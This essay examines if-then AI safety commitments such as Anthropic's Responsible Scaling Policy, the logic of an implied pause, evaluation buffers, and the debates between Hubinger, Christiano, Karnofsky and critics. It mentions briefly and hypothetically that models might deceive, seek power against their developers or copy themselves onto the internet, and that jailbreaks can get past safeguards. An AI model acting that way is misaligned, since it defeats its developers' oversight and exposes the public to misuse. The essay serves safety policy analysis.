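# The implied pause in if-then AI safety commitments

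## What an if-then commitment requires when safeguards are late

An if-then commitment is an AI developer's promise about a model it has not built yet. It has the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". X is a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks or planning an attack with a biological weapon. Y is the protection the developer thinks a model with that ability would need. The capability threshold, or "tripwire", is the level of ability at which the promise takes effect. Developers publish these promises in documents called safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

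The idea of if-then commitments began in 2023 at ARC Evals, a non-profit, now called METR, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its September 2023 post *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* described a policy in which a developer states how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. The group credited Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier, with advice from ARC Evals, and for a while "RSP" was the general name. The phrase "if-then" commitments comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which urged the major AI companies to make them promptly, as a stopgap until governments had finished writing regulations.

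OpenAI published a first version of its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed no framework for six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Most of these commitments remain voluntary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, judged the effectiveness of the frameworks uncertain, partly because outsiders have so little information for checking whether a developer complies.

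Karnofsky worked through one commitment in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Its threshold is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. A model crosses the threshold if it gives someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise, something like a better than one-in-ten chance of success. The developer must then limit misuse, so that even a determined user reliably fails to get the advice. It must also secure the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy can run the model and undo its training to refuse.

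### From the promise to the pause

Suppose a developer has made this commitment and its next model will probably cross the threshold, but neither safeguard is close to ready. What does the commitment require the developer to do?

The commitment rules out one state of affairs, in which the capability is present and the safeguards are absent. Write X for "the developer has a model with the capability" and Y for "the safeguards are in place". The rule is then

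not (X and not Y), at every moment,

which is logically the same as "Y, or not X". So a developer can comply by supplying the safeguards, and it can also comply by going without the capability. If the safeguards cannot be ready before some month S, then Y is false until S whatever anyone does, and going without the capability is the only way left. A developer whose ordinary work would produce X before S has to stop that work, or at least enough of it that X does not arrive. That halt is the implied pause. It follows even if nobody wrote the word "pause" anywhere in the document.

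Anthropic spelled the inference out. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) the company told readers that following its scheme "implies" a commitment to pause whenever its ability to build more capable models outran its ability to comply with the matching safety measures. (Anthropic has replaced that text several times since, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a differently organised document. The 2023 version remains useful because it lays out the mechanics so plainly.)

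The argument assumes that the developer controls whether it has the capability. This seems right, since models do not become more capable by themselves, but the developer has to control more than its large training runs. METR counted better tools, better prompting and fine-tuning as "scaling", along with anything else that pushes a system beyond what people have seen before. A developer that stopped its large runs but kept improving the software around an existing model could still cross the threshold.

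The implied pause also depends on the developer being unable to keep improving its models while leaving out the one dangerous skill. If it could do that, it could comply without pausing. Karnofsky mentioned removing dangerous knowledge as a possible safeguard, but warned that developers would struggle to find all the relevant training data, that removing it might hurt a model's general grasp of chemistry or biology, and that there were no well-established methods for making a finished model unlearn something. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues were somewhat more hopeful about data filtering, especially for broad domains of knowledge, but still described unlearning as fragile. To the extent that selective removal works, the developer has to pause only the research that would bring back the dangerous skill. METR guessed that skill with biological weapons would come alongside very beneficial abilities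 such as medical research, which suggests that the two are hard to separate cleanly.

### Two readings of the same sentence

The commitment "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place" can be read in a weaker sense that does not imply a pause.

A landlord promises to send a plumber within a day if the boiler breaks, and the plumber comes on the third day. She has broken her promise and the tenant can complain, but nobody would say that she has to shut the building. The rule that anyone who drives must have insurance works differently. A driver whose insurance has not come through has to leave the car at home until it does.

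Philosophers call this a difference of scope. On the narrow-scope reading, the "must" applies only to the safeguards, and only after the capability has appeared. Once the model can do X, the developer has a duty to supply Y. Being late breaches that duty but creates no further one. On the wide-scope reading, the "must" covers the whole conditional. The developer must ensure that the capability never exists without the safeguards, either by having the safeguards ready or by holding back the capability. Only the wide-scope reading yields the derivation above.

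Even under the narrow reading, a developer that knows it will be unable to supply the safeguards has some reason to stop, just as a diner with an empty wallet should not order a meal, though her duty to pay begins only once she has eaten. But that reason comes from ordinary good faith, and the developer can reply that it honestly expected to catch up, or that the model was worth having the safeguards a few months late. Neither reply helps under the wide-scope rule, just as the uninsured driver may not drive on Tuesday even if she expects her papers to arrive on Thursday.

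Both readings have support in print. In a 2023 paper, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues defined the commitments as specific safety measures that companies will take if red-line capabilities turn up in their systems. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* similarly defines them as protocols that trigger particular responses, such as stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring, when a model reaches a threshold. Someone who had read only these definitions could reasonably believe that companies had promised to install protections when the time came and had promised nothing about stopping. Bengio and colleagues did write about halting the development and deployment of exceptionally capable systems until adequate protections exist, but as a power that governments should be ready to use.

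In his definition, Karnofsky followed "risk mitigations Y must be in place" with the commitment that "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development" so that the mitigations can be present in time. This addition makes sense only on the stronger reading. "In time" implies a deadline, which can only be the arrival of the capability. On the weaker reading, the duty does not begin until the capability arrives, so there would be nothing to be in time for. The addition was deliberate. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) repeated the clause twice and described the stronger safeguards as due by the time a model crosses the threshold.

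This settles what the most careful explanation of the idea means, but what any given company committed to depends on the wording of its own policy.

### Why the pause has to start before the threshold

On the stronger reading, a developer whose safeguards are late must stop training before a test shows the capability. By the time a test shows it, the developer already has a model with the capability on its servers and no safeguards, which is the combination the commitment forbids. Karnofsky wrote that a developer that cannot supply the safeguards should "not deploy or even store" a model over the threshold, and that it would therefore probably have to pause further development once warning signs appeared.

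To stop short of a red line, a developer must know where it is, and tests are poor at locating it. An evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, because the same model may succeed with a different prompt, better tools or further training. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues concluded that decisions which depend on a model staying below a red line need large safety margins, and that better tests would allow smaller ones. Karnofsky noted that most practical tests set tasks much easier than the real danger, such as answering questions about biology instead of guiding a novice through making a weapon, so a model that fails them is probably far from the threshold. A pass leaves it unclear whether the model is close, but a developer can choose to treat it as the signal to act.

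The distance between that signal and the threshold is the buffer. Anthropic's 2023 policy measured it in effective compute, roughly the computing power that training a model would have taken without any improvements in technique. The company promised to test its models after every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to have the tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute of the level it was worried about. In the worst case, a model barely misses the trigger at one test and its effective compute grows fourfold before the next, which leaves a factor of 1.5 before the threshold. With a threefold buffer, the same model could have passed the threshold between two tests.

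The warning time a compute buffer provides depends on how fast effective compute grows. With hypothetical growth rates, a sixfold buffer would give twelve months' warning if effective compute grew sixfold in a year, but only six months' if it grew thirty-sixfold. A developer that speeds up therefore has less time between the alarm and the danger unless it also widens the buffer. Bengio and colleagues found that the frameworks differ in how much buffer they leave between evaluations and thresholds.

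Wide buffers lead to more false alarms. METR worried from the beginning that nobody might manage to build tests that catch the early signs without constant false alarms. Anthropic's procedure allowed for false alarms. If a test triggered before the security measures were in place, the company would pause training and study the model. If the model turned out to be well short of the danger, the company would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. Even a false alarm would therefore have meant some pause, though presumably a short one.

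### When the developer finds the capability too late

If buffers fail, a developer can no longer follow the rule "do not let this happen" and needs another instruction. In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm called such instructions contrary-to-duty imperatives, because they apply when people have already done something they should not have done. For example, "do not start fires in the forest" is a duty, and "if you have started one, call the fire brigade" is a contrary-to-duty imperative. Someone who starts a fire and then calls the fire brigade has still broken the first rule.

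Anthropic's first policy had a rule for prevention and two for repair. If a model was close to the next level of risk, the company would not resume training until it had defined the next safety level and put that level's containment measures in place. If a model had already passed the next level during training, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights, and its chief executive, head of information security and others would decide whether the danger warranted deleting the weights. If customers were already using a model whose abilities the tests had understated, the company would stop deploying it to new customers and look for serious risks in the existing uses. In an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly. Anthropic expected that in most cases, because of the buffer, it would not have to withdraw the model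 altogether.

That last provision is milder than the prevention rule. A company without the required safeguards may not train a model past the threshold, but once a deployed model has crossed it, the company may keep serving paying customers while it adds protections. There are sensible reasons for the difference, since cutting off customers overnight does harm and the buffer means the model may still be slightly below the real danger. But it also creates a temptation. If locking the weights away afterwards counted as keeping the promise, a developer could train through every threshold, secure the weights each time and never pause. Anthropic's wording blocked this by calling an overshoot in training a "failure" and requiring a post-mortem and a policy change to prevent a repeat.

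### Which missing safeguard stops what

"Pause" has had two different meanings, and an example METR gave in 2023 illustrates the difference. METR imagined a language model that could guide would-be terrorists through developing a biological weapon. Its developer needs (a) misuse limits that stop any user, inside or outside the company, from getting that help, and (b) information security strong enough to keep malicious actors from stealing the weights.

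METR held that without (a), the developer must not deploy the model. Without (b), it must secure the weights as well as it can and avoid developing further models with such capabilities until its security is good enough. The first response is a deployment pause, in which the developer stops releasing or using a model but may continue work on others. The second is a development pause, in which it stops training or otherwise improving more capable models.

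The difference arises because withholding access to a model prevents users from misusing it but doesn't prevent theft. The weights can be stolen once they are stored on a disk, even if the model is never released. Anthropic divided its safeguards the same way in 2023, with deployment measures governing when it could use a model and containment measures governing when it could train one. By METR's count at the end of 2025, nine of the twelve published frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

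| Misuse limits | Weight security | What METR's example requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | Ready | No pause |
| Missing | Ready | Deployment pause: no use of the model, inside the company or out |
| Ready | Missing | Development pause: secure the existing weights as well as possible, build no further models of this kind |
| Missing | Missing | Both |

The division is less clean in practice than in the table. METR's ban on deployment included internal use, and AI companies use their own models heavily for research. Anthropic's deployment measures also applied to internal uses, including reinforcement-learning training and other research and development. A deployment pause that covered these uses would slow development too. A deployment pause can also be partial. Anthropic left open the option of giving a small group of vetted users access to a dangerous model, for instance for cancer research,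 if it could do so safely. Such access restrictions are a crude safeguard that a developer can set up quickly, so a developer that lacks other safeguards against misuse may release the model narrowly instead of withholding it. There are fewer partial measures for weak security, although for models able to copy themselves and survive on the internet, METR mentioned confining the system to extremely secure settings as a possible alternative to pausing development.

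Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the limits on misuse, at least with the technology Karnofsky was describing in 2024. Safeguard (a) is therefore unavailable for an open release, rather than just late, and a strict commitment would bar developers from publishing any model over the threshold until that changes. Karnofsky thought there was a case for such a rule but left open whether it would be worth the loss, given how useful open models are.

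Both kinds of pause are also unilateral by default, because the promise binds only the developer that made it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described its policy as unilateral and called the commitment to pause or delay perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. METR recognized that careful developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, and suggested an escape clause for that situation. Without such a clause, a rival's progress doesn't change what the commitment requires.

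### How long the pause lasts

The length of a development pause depends on three dates or durations. Let C be the month in which the developer would reach the threshold if it carried on at its normal pace, S the month in which the required safeguards will be ready, and b the buffer, in months. The developer has to stop at month C − b unless the safeguards are ready by then, and it may resume at S. The pause therefore lasts

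max(0, S − (C − b)) months,

that is, the time from the stopping point to the arrival of the safeguards, or zero if the safeguards come first.

If the capability is due at month 24 and the buffer is 3 months, the stopping point is month 21. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Safeguards ready | S − (C − b) | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Month 20 | 20 − 21 = −1 | None |
| Month 23 | 23 − 21 = 2 | 2 months |
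| Month 60 | 60 − 21 = 39 | 39 months |
| No known date | Undefined | Indefinite |

In the month-23 row, the developer still has to pause for two months, even though the safeguards arrive a month before the capability was due. The buffer requires this because at month 21 the developer does not know exactly how close the threshold is, and has agreed not to find out by crossing it. The buffer also makes the 39-month pause 3 months longer than the gap between month 24 and month 60. A developer certain of all its dates could restart at month 57 and reach the capability just as the safeguards were finished, but Anthropic's 2023 rule allowed training to resume only once the containment measures were in place.

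A developer may have to pause either because its safeguards are late or because capabilities arrive early. A company with safeguards due at month 20 looks safe in the table. But if capabilities improve faster than it forecast and the threshold moves up from month 24 to month 18, the stopping point becomes month 15 and the company must pause for 5 months, even though its safety teams delivered on schedule.

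Different safeguards are also due at different stages. In this example, development can't continue past month 21 without weight security, while misuse limits are needed only for release. If security is ready at month 20 and misuse limits at month 30, development continues without a break, the model is finished at month 24, and its release waits six months. If the two dates are swapped, development stops from month 21 to month 30, and the remaining three months of work produce the capability at month 33, nine months late. The same ten-month gap between the safeguards therefore delays the developer more when security is the later one.

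The formula treats S as fixed, but it probably isn't. A pause frees people and computing power, and Anthropic said in 2023 that it would use one to work on the missing security and other measures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop, with partners keeping access to the models they already had. If the pause doubled the pace of safeguard work, the 39 months would shrink to 19.5. But METR described a camp that believes developers must keep building more advanced systems to understand the threats at all. If that camp is right about some safeguard, a pause would delay S.

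The bottom rows of the table, where safeguards are five years away or have no date, deserve serious weight. Karnofsky argued that if-then commitments are a poor fit for risks that a developer can remove quickly and cheaply, because it should simply take the precaution as soon as the risk looks plausible. The commitments are for protections that need long preparation or even new inventions. His examples were misuse limits that hold up against determined users, strong security for weights, and assurance that a model will not seek power against its developer's wishes. He saw no guarantee that anyone would solve the problem of misuse limits on any particular schedule, and said it was unclear how or when developers could reliably provide the assurance against power-seeking. So the safeguards that most need an if-then commitment are also the ones most likely to be late, and for some of them nobody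 can estimate S. METR acknowledged this in 2023, when it wrote that for the most extreme capabilities a policy might commit its developer to an indefinite pause.

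## The view that the commitments are conditional pauses

METR's original design allowed for an indefinite pause. In 2023, METR listed five components of a good policy. One was how the developer would respond if dangerous capabilities passed the stated limits and the developer could not quickly improve its protections. METR asked whether the developer is "prepared to pause further capability improvements" until the protections are good enough. The two capabilities it had in mind for an indefinite pause were the potential to cause human extinction and the ability to automate AI research, which could quickly lead to the first. Containing either might take major advances in the basic science of AI safety, and METR thought it would be hard to predict how long those would take.

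On this view, an RSP is a pause that a developer agrees to in advance, with a trigger that starts it and a condition that ends it. METR expected the idea to suit both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, development would halt only where dangerous capabilities appeared.

METR never claimed that conditional pauses were better than stopping everyone at once. On 26 October 2023, a month after publishing the post, it changed the wording because some readers feared the post would seem to present RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, and to favor conditional pauses over an immediate pause even if the world could reliably achieve a global one. The revised text called voluntary commitments insufficient, and a footnote added that METR's staff held varying views on pausing.

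### Hubinger's argument

The view got its slogan from Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Hubinger worked at Anthropic and had helped to draft its policy, which he disclosed at the start. He was writing during a campaign for an AI pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, had published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hubinger thought the campaign was building useful public support for regulation but had no coherent policy, so a company or government willing to act would not know what to do.

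Hubinger argued that RSPs filled this gap. Anyone who wants a pause presumably has some idea of what must be true before it can end, and an RSP can include that condition. Someone with no such condition wants a stop, which he sympathized with but considered unrealistic for the time being. He thought the best route even to a full stop was an RSP with requirements that were essentially impossible to meet.

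He then sketched how the plan might succeed. Developers promise to stop scaling at certain levels of capability and to resume only when they meet safety targets. Governments see the system in place and turn it into law. Eventually models become capable enough that they might take over from humans. To keep scaling, a developer must then show that it understands its model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception. Developers that can't must stop until researchers solve interpretability, the problem of working out what is going on inside a model. That gives them a strong reason to move people and money from scaling into interpretability.

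The pause in this story could last for years, and by then it would be a legal requirement for every developer.

### Whether a pause needs an agreed ending

Several people disputed that a proposal for a pause must include a condition for resuming. One commenter under Hubinger's post suggested resuming when scientists have a much clearer idea of how to build highly capable AI without a large risk of extinction. Nobody could turn that condition into a benchmark in 2023, so the commenter thought a pause had to stay vague for technical reasons. Another worried that demanding measurable conditions too early would lead researchers to measure whatever was easy to measure.

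Hubinger replied that he was demanding concreteness only where it was possible. He thought developers could already run good capability evaluations, which check whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried. He agreed that nobody knew how to reliably run safety evaluations, which check whether the model would try. He wanted RSPs to contain an "explicitly empty hole" where the safety tests for the most dangerous models would later go.

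This is candid, but it weakens his contrast with the campaigners. For models that might take over, his RSP would have specified when the pause begins but not what ends it. A campaigner who says "stop now, and we'll work out later what it takes to restart" also leaves that open, so the two differ mainly over when the pause should start.

Hubinger asked a defender of the six-month proposal how much longer than six months the pause would last and when, if ever, it would end. The defender granted that the criteria for ending it might well resemble RSPs, but wanted a moratorium on scaling until internationally acceptable RSPs were in place.

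A commenter signing as "aaguirre", apparently Anthony Aguirre of the FLI, objected to the assumption that a pause is temporary. He wrote that developers may reach a point where nobody knows how to make the next generation of systems safe, and that it may not even be possible. In that case, he argued, they should build nothing bigger unless they can demonstrate safety to an outside body. He also doubted that a company could judge its own case, because the competition that drives scaling now would push it to avoid pausing and, if it did pause "until" it believed things were safe, to resume as soon as it could.

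Logically, Hubinger can accept most of this. An RSP could include the resumption condition "Resume only when you have shown outsiders that it is safe," and if nobody ever met it, the pause would never end. The point about who judges is harder for his view to accommodate, at least for a voluntary RSP, because the company that wants to resume also decides whether it may.

### Whether tests can start it

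An RSP can only start a pause if the developer notices that it has reached the trigger. Hubinger claimed in his post that developers could run capability evaluations "reliably and robustly" with fine-tuning and careful engineering. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, strongly disagreed, because new tools and new prompting methods, such as step-by-step reasoning, keep increasing what existing models can do. Users may therefore find capabilities in a model that the developer's tests missed.

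Hubinger conceded that his statement was probably too strong, but thought the problem was manageable. He wrote that step-by-step reasoning did not help much on most tasks, and that such gains were small next to those from scaling. That argument is much weaker now, because developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, with large gains on hard problems. His other suggestion, which holds up better, was that a developer could test whether a model can correct its own errors. That ability would make the surrounding software much more powerful, so once a model passed the test, the developer would release it only where the developer could examine the software in advance.

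Hubinger also thought that the exact choice of tests did not matter much. He expected most dangerous capabilities to rise together, so a test for any of them would give warning of the rest, and developers could check whether the correlation held. A commenter replied that the correlation would probably break once companies had a reason to pass, because they would try to suppress the skills being tested, and those skills would no longer indicate the others. This worry about incentives seems right to me, though it applies less to a company that wants to know whether its models are dangerous.

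### The price of promising

Hubinger's next reason was that the strictest conditions in an RSP apply only to future models, and companies and governments are much more willing to give up value they might have later than value they have now. People who doubt that today's methods will lead to dangerous AI expect the conditions never to apply, so they don't think they are giving anything up.

Suppose a pause would cost a company 100 if it happened today. The company thinks there is a 30% chance that its promise will come due, in about three years, and it discounts future costs at 20% a year. The promise then costs it

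0.3 × 100 / 1.2³ ≈ 17.

These numbers are invented, but they show why signing is easier than stopping. But if the threshold is reached in three years and the safeguards are missing, the probability is 1 and no discount applies, so the cost is back to 100. The premise explains why companies would make the promise, but it gives no reason to expect them to keep it. Hubinger's plan relied on governments to make them keep it, since the law was supposed to be in place before the most expensive conditions applied.

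Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an October 2023 interview that the company's plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". A commenter quoted this as a sign that Amodei liked RSPs partly because they constrained scaling so little. But someone who believes in conditional pauses could say the same thing, since a conditional pause is not meant to slow development until there is danger. The remark doesn't show what Amodei would do if slowing down became necessary.

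### Agreement among people who disagree about the risk

Karnofsky made the political case in *We're Not Ready* (2023), where he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at somewhere between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on roughly the current path. If everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on work on general improvements to AI capabilities and the algorithms behind them, and on building more of the specialized hardware. The pause would end when there was a clear way to go a little further at negligible risk, and resume before the risk stopped being negligible. He thought this cycle of pauses and small steps could plausibly take decades.

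But most people did not share Karnofsky's views. Some thought the risks were far-fetched, some expected safety work to keep up with help from more advanced models, and some thought the risks were real but small and cared more about the United States staying ahead. Karnofsky believed that all of them should be able to support RSPs, and that this could produce a much broader consensus around conditional pausing than around an immediate pause, which would make good regulation easier to get. He added that people can agree on some conditions for a pause without agreeing that those are the only ones, and can revise the list later. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal.

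The weakness of such a consensus is that its members expect different things to happen. Sceptics support the conditional pause because they think it will probably never be triggered, and worried people support it because they think it probably will be. If the trigger is met, the sceptics may find it easier to dispute the test than to accept the pause. Agreement in 2023 is therefore only modest evidence that the parties will agree at the threshold, unless they have also settled what would count as crossing it.

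Some commenters also questioned Karnofsky's claim that an immediate pause lacked support. One pointed to surveys suggesting that the public would back a strongly enforced global pause. Another thought the public might accept a pause on scaling but would balk at one that effectively dismantled large parts of the chip industry.

### Waiting for the trigger or stopping now

Supporters of conditional pauses also preferred them to an immediate halt because a later pause would give safety researchers more capable models to study. They expected evidence of danger to accumulate as models improved, which would increase the political will for a long pause. A conditional rule also wouldn't require anyone to give up something they were already doing.

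Karnofsky mainly worried that a campaign for an immediate pause would produce a partial one. A ban on large training runs might leave developers free to improve algorithms, build up hardware and get more out of existing models. When the ban ended, progress could be extraordinarily fast, and people might feel that the campaigners had raised a false alarm. He thought a moratorium would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, if the US Congress passed it with broad public support and intended it to last until scientists could bound the risks. But he thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was spotty and the next administration was likely to overturn it.

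An immediate pause, however, is simpler to explain and harder to game, and it does not depend on a test detecting danger in time. A conditional pause permits scaling until there is evidence of danger, which is risky if the evidence might come too late. One of Hubinger's critics shared his intuition that the next generation of models was unlikely to threaten human survival, but did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk below 1% (80 million deaths in expectation, out of eight billion people) for each tenfold increase in computing power.

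Christiano answered this kind of worry in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He thought an immediate pause would be safest in an ideal world, but that the risk was still low enough that a company or country could defensibly continue if it had a good enough plan for detecting and responding to danger. A commenter who agreed with almost everything else in the post replied that continuing might be defensible for one company but was not sensible for the world as a whole.

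Much of the dispute was about what was achievable. Christiano and Karnofsky both thought a well-enforced global pause that included hardware would reduce risk more than RSPs would. Christiano was less sure about a pause on large training runs in the West alone, because development might move to laxer countries, and continued hardware improvements would allow faster catch-up later. One commenter under Hubinger's post similarly ranked a strict international pause of perhaps twenty years first, then good RSPs, then a weak pause such as one lab ceasing to scale.

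### How much more likely a pause becomes

Christiano's central claim was that even preliminary policies like Anthropic's reduce risk by creating urgency around safeguards and by "increasing the probability of a pause" if developers can't put those safeguards in place quickly enough. He argued that if protective measures never improved, developers would have to pause at some point. In his view, they should try to avoid needing to pause, but they should plan for it and tell outsiders under what conditions they would do it.

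He estimated that very good RSPs, effectively implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. This seemed wild to a commenter, who expected even almost perfect tests to produce a pause of a few years at most. The commenter thought that even a strong international treaty would only lower the risk of catastrophe from about 60% to about 50%, and that the remaining risk depended on how hard it is to make AI safe.

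Christiano replied that if the problem turned out to be extremely hard, very good RSPs would require a much longer pause. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the world could hold off for many years if it understood the danger well enough. But he said he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development", and he did not know whether such a pause was feasible even with good evidence of danger. He thought most of the risk came from failing to manage dangers that people had already noticed.

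The tenfold figure is therefore an estimate for a world with RSPs and effective regulation. Christiano claimed only that a voluntary policy at one company makes a pause more likely, and he gave no number for that case.

### From a promise to a law

The last premise, on which the others depend, is that voluntary adoption makes later regulation easier. Hubinger argued that governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of companies have committed to safety standards and the other 20% are going ahead without them, because the solution is obvious. He also thought early successes would bring more influence for achieving later ones. METR expected companies to work out the practical details and train people whom regulators could then hire. Christiano also hoped that voluntary adoption would help regulation, and said he would have had significant reservations about RSPs if he had thought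 they would make it harder.

Companies did adopt the commitments, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes their frameworks as a foundation for regulation, including in California. But Hubinger's story needed stronger laws, which would have stopped developers from scaling.

At the start of 2025, a reviewer reread Hubinger's post and found it mostly reasonable, except that it did not say how unlikely companies were to pause unilaterally for as long as it took to reach a reasonable level of safety. The reviewer thought the slogan "voluntary RSPs are pauses done right" was wrong, but could be roughly right for RSPs imposed through regulation, preferably international. The reviewer still considered voluntary RSPs useful if the company was open about when it would proceed without adequate safety. The reviewer also thought it unlikely that 80% of companies would have a reasonable RSP if powerful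 AI came soon. Even Anthropic had not yet written its requirements for the more dangerous level known as ASL-4.

Hubinger objected that he had emphasized regulation about as strongly as possible, since government action was the second step of his plan. The reviewer agreed that he had, but thought the title implied something else. Both points are fair. The plan included regulation from the start, but the title and his advice to campaigners were about RSPs in general, and the only RSP that existed when he wrote was voluntary.

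In 2026, after Anthropic had rewritten its policy, Hubinger told critics that they should put less weight on his original route to safety. He wrote that it had always depended heavily on RSPs turning into regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely. He still maintained that Anthropic's first policy had stated clearly when the company would pause. His critics answered that a company free to change the policy had not committed to pausing.

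## The view that the purpose was preparation and not a pause

Karnofsky answered those critics differently in February 2026, on the day Anthropic released the third version of its policy. He argued that the commitments existed to make companies prepare for dangerous models, and that a pause had never been one of their main goals. He wrote that the views were his own and not Anthropic's. He was defending his own work, having helped METR develop and pitch the idea in 2023. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year later, joined the company full-time in January 2025, and led the rewrite, which removed the implied promise to pause unilaterally. He is also married to Anthropic's president. He therefore knows unusually well how the policy worked inside Anthropic, but also has unusually strong reasons to conclude that the company should not have to stop.

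### Three goals

Karnofsky's first goal was to create forcing functions, public targets that make an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. If a company had said that training a model with some capability was unsafe without certain safeguards, he expected it to try very hard to put them in place.

He also wanted a testbed for regulation. A legislature can more easily require a safeguard that several developers already use or agree is important. He hoped that if political will was strong, lawmakers would treat the companies' practices as a minimum and require more, but if it was weak, those practices might be the best anyone could get.

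The remaining goal was common knowledge about the risks. Karnofsky hoped developers would connect their tests to specific ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so that people would generally know whether models were becoming dangerous.

He listed a substantial voluntary pause separately, as "not a core goal". He did not think it totally implausible that a few developers with a large lead over everyone else might slow down somewhat because of their policies. But he had never counted on it, and none of the three goals depended on it.

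This is a claim about purpose, but a commitment can require something that nobody wants to happen. A building contract may charge the builder for every week the house is late. The client would rather have the house on time than collect the money, but a late builder still owes it. So even if Karnofsky is right about what he and his colleagues hoped for, Anthropic's policy could still have required a pause. His account is more relevant to whether the commitments are useful without the threat of a pause, as he believes, or only because of it.

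### What the targets did inside Anthropic

Anthropic's earlier policies grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Karnofsky's best evidence comes from ASL-3, the level for models that might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. It concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model answers something its developer trained it to refuse. He believes Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks on these topics became stronger than they would have without something very much like the RSP.

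Researchers built Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen for dangerous requests and answers, largely because the policy put pressure on them. Deploying the classifiers then took work from people across the company. Engineers fitted them into the live product and tried to keep their running costs low. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, ruled on requests for exemptions, and worked with partners to put the same protections in place. Many of these people were busy and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a publicly declared goal, only some of them would have made this work a priority, and the defences would have been weak because so many things had to go right.

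None of this required an ironclad promise. According to Karnofsky, everyone in the company knew that leadership had publicly backed the goal, so anyone whose decision endangered it met resistance and might have to justify the decision to senior staff. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it published a report explaining why it believed it met the standard. Later, when staff considered an exemption or a change to the classifiers, people often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the report's next update. They could still make the change, but they had a reason to reconsider. The company's announcement of the 2026 rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also lists "an internal forcing function" first among the ways the company had hoped the policy would work.

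The results for security were more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security work faster and to focus on egress bandwidth controls, which limit how quickly data can leave its systems and so make it hard to steal anything as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky thought these controls were a pretty good bet, but he worried that the company had neglected duller improvements that would help against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop a sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such insiders, and he believed Anthropic would probably have met that lower standard even without the egress controls.

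Karnofsky thought the targets did harm at the higher levels. ASL-4 and the levels beyond it were largely undefined, but people generally understood them to require protection against state-backed attackers. The urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared at these levels. Teams could try long shots that would probably waste their effort, or improve security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply soon. The prospect of a forced pause also created pressure to judge that models had not crossed the thresholds.

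This is useful testimony, but it comes from one company and one insider with a stake in the matter, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have built without the policy. Karnofsky was unsure whether the jailbreak work deserved all the effort it received. The success at ASL-3 also complicates his view, because it happened while the policy still said that Anthropic would hold back models it could not protect. His 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment quotes Anthropic as saying that several teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready by the time ASL-3 models arrived. That deadline mattered partly because missing it was supposed to stop the company, so the evidence can't show how much the threat of a pause drove the work and how much the prospect of embarrassment did.

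### Targets a company can reach

Karnofsky concluded from these cases that a target should be ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. He compared this to a 5K, which he runs faster when he aims for a personal record than when he aims for the world record. The original policies had instead started from the safeguards that would make the risk low, whether or not a company could build them in time. He had gone along with this in 2023 because he expected companies to push back on the impossible parts, and because some parts that looked impossible might turn out to be feasible. He assumed people would eventually "figure something out" if the rest remained impossible. He did not expect the policies to become hard unilateral commitments that were very difficult to revise.

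"Robustly beneficial" means that the goal should still look worthwhile after the company has learned more. Making weights very hard to steal is good, but the same effort might instead provide weaker protection against many more threats. Similarly, strong jailbreak defences on a few topics might be less valuable than moderate defences on many.

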